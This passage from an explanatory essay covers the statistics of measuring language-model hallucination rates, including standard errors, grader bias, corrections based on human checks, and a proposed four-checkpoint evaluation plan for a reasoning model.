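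The larger set loses much of this advantage within a single subject. Vectara sorts its articles into ten categories, including law and medicine. If the categories were equally large, each would have about 770 articles, and a two-point gap within one category would be only 1.3 standard errors.

Testers can often measure the gap between two models more precisely without adding articles, because both models summarise the same ones. For example, if both models hallucinate on 70 of 1,000 articles, only the first on another 30 and only the second on another 50, the rates are still 10% and 12%. The shared failures cancel out, so the standard error of the gap depends on the 80 articles on which the verdicts differ. It falls to 0.9 points, which makes the gap 2.2 standard errors. Outsiders could do this calculation if leaderboards published a verdict for every article.

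Conditional rates are less precise than the size of the test suggests. Fable 5.2 failed to answer 21% of AA-Omniscience v1.1 correctly, so its hallucination rate is calculated from about 630 questions, not all 3,000. The measured rate is 57% with a standard error of about two points, so the true rate could easily be 53% or 61%.

Testing on more examples makes a measured hallucination rate more precise but doesn't correct a biased grader. Suppose two models both hallucinate in 8% of their summaries, and a grader catches 80% of those cases for both. It also wrongly flags 2% of the first model's good summaries and 5% of the second's, perhaps because the second model paraphrases more. The published rates would be about 8% and 11%, and this false difference would remain even if the test used a million articles.

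### Proposals and what they cost

The easiest improvement is to report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, since graders often assign these labels already. Readers could then apply their own penalty for wrong answers. The main drawback is that the leaderboard would no longer have a single winner. Its designers would also have to decide how to treat partial answers and hedges. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in the prompt. This would also show whether a model can adjust its guessing, but testers would have to repeat the whole run for each target.

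A second proposal is to compare a reasoning model with an earlier checkpoint, to see what training changed, and with the same model run without reasoning, to see what the trace changes. Running the model without reasoning takes little compute because the replies are shorter. The checkpoint is harder to get. Developers of open models such as Olmo 3 publish theirs, but only the developer of a commercial model has its checkpoints, and may not want to reveal that a late stage of training made the model less reliable. An early checkpoint may also need a different prompt, which makes it harder to attribute differences to training.

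For summaries, evaluators could separate true additions from false ones. This would distinguish a model that calls *Rio* an animated film from one that invents a casualty figure. Doing so takes much more work than testing faithfulness, because someone has to look beyond the source to check whether each added detail is true. FaithJudge, the grader from Tamber and colleagues, had trouble with the "benign" label, so people would have to do most of this checking. They could save time by reading only the summaries that an automatic grader flags, but then they would miss every false addition that the grader passed.

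The same human labels can be used to check the grader, as long as the annotators also read some of the summaries it passed. Suppose a grader flags 120 of a model's 1,000 summaries. Annotators check 100 of those and confirm 75%. They also check 200 of the summaries that the grader passed and find hallucinations in 3%. The corrected rate is

0.12 × 0.75 + 0.88 × 0.03 = 11.6%

The corrected rate is close to the original 12%, but only because the false alarms and the misses nearly cancel out. They may not cancel for another model, so the check has to cover every model in the comparison. The corrected rate also has a standard error of about 1.4 points, mostly because the estimate of missed hallucinations is based on six summaries. Annotators would have to read many more summaries to distinguish two models that differ by two points.

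A panel of graders from different companies is a cheaper partial safeguard. Artificial Analysis uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to judge one of its tests of office work, to reduce bias towards any one model family, but AA-Omniscience has a single grader. A panel doesn't help with errors that all of its members make, such as accepting a plausible detail that isn't in the source.

Finally, people could choose a test that resembles the intended use and ignore overall rankings. For legal work, Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of practice. Three judges compare each response with the source documents, and a response with a material hallucination earns no credit even if the rest is right. That standard suits a law firm better than a closed-book quiz. But 120 tasks are too few to separate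 models with similar scores, the judges have to decide which errors are material, and the results are of little use for judging models in medicine or customer service. A company with an unusual task would have to build its own test.

### A plan for a new reasoning model

Suppose a developer has trained a reasoning model to answer employees' questions from company documents and wants to know whether the training made it hallucinate more. The developer should test two checkpoints, one from just before reinforcement learning and one from the end of training, each with reasoning on and off. The earlier checkpoint must already have had supervised training on reasoning examples so that it can use both modes. All four versions should get the same prompts and sampling settings. With reasoning off, the model should have enough room to show its working in the answer, which HalluWorld's short limit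 did not allow.

The test would have 4,000 items:

- 2,000 tasks that the model should complete from company documents
- 1,000 closed-book questions on the same subjects
- 500 questions that the documents can't answer, and 500 nearly identical ones that they can

Running every item once on the four versions produces 16,000 replies. Repeating 500 items four more times adds 8,000 and shows how often the answers change from run to run. With 2,000 document tasks, the difference between rates of 10% and 12% would be about two standard errors if the samples were independent, and probably more because all four versions get the same tasks.

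An automatic grader would mark all the replies. For each version, two people who don't know which version produced a reply would then check 100 document answers that the grader flagged and 200 that it passed. They would label each unsupported claim as true, false or impossible to verify. At five minutes a reply, the 2,400 judgements would take 200 hours, probably the largest expense in the plan. A sample of this size could reveal a grader bias of about four points towards one version, but not a smaller one.

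The four versions are necessary because each pair of them could suggest a different conclusion. Imagine these shares of wrong answers to the closed-book questions:

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20% | 16% |
| After reinforcement learning | 27% | 23% |

Switching reasoning on in the finished model cuts wrong answers by four points. When both checkpoints are tested with reasoning on, training raises wrong answers by seven points. Comparing the finished model with reasoning on to the earlier checkpoint answering directly, which is closest to how many studies compare released models, shows an increase of three points. All three figures are correct, and the developer needs all of them to decide what to fix.

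Before looking at the results, the developer should write down what would delay the release. It might require that false claims in document answers rise by no more than one point from the earlier checkpoint, and that refusals of answerable questions rise by no more than two. If the results are too imprecise to tell whether the model meets a limit, the developer should add items before deciding. It should then publish the counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions for all four versions, along with the prompts, the settings and the grade for every item that isn't confidential.
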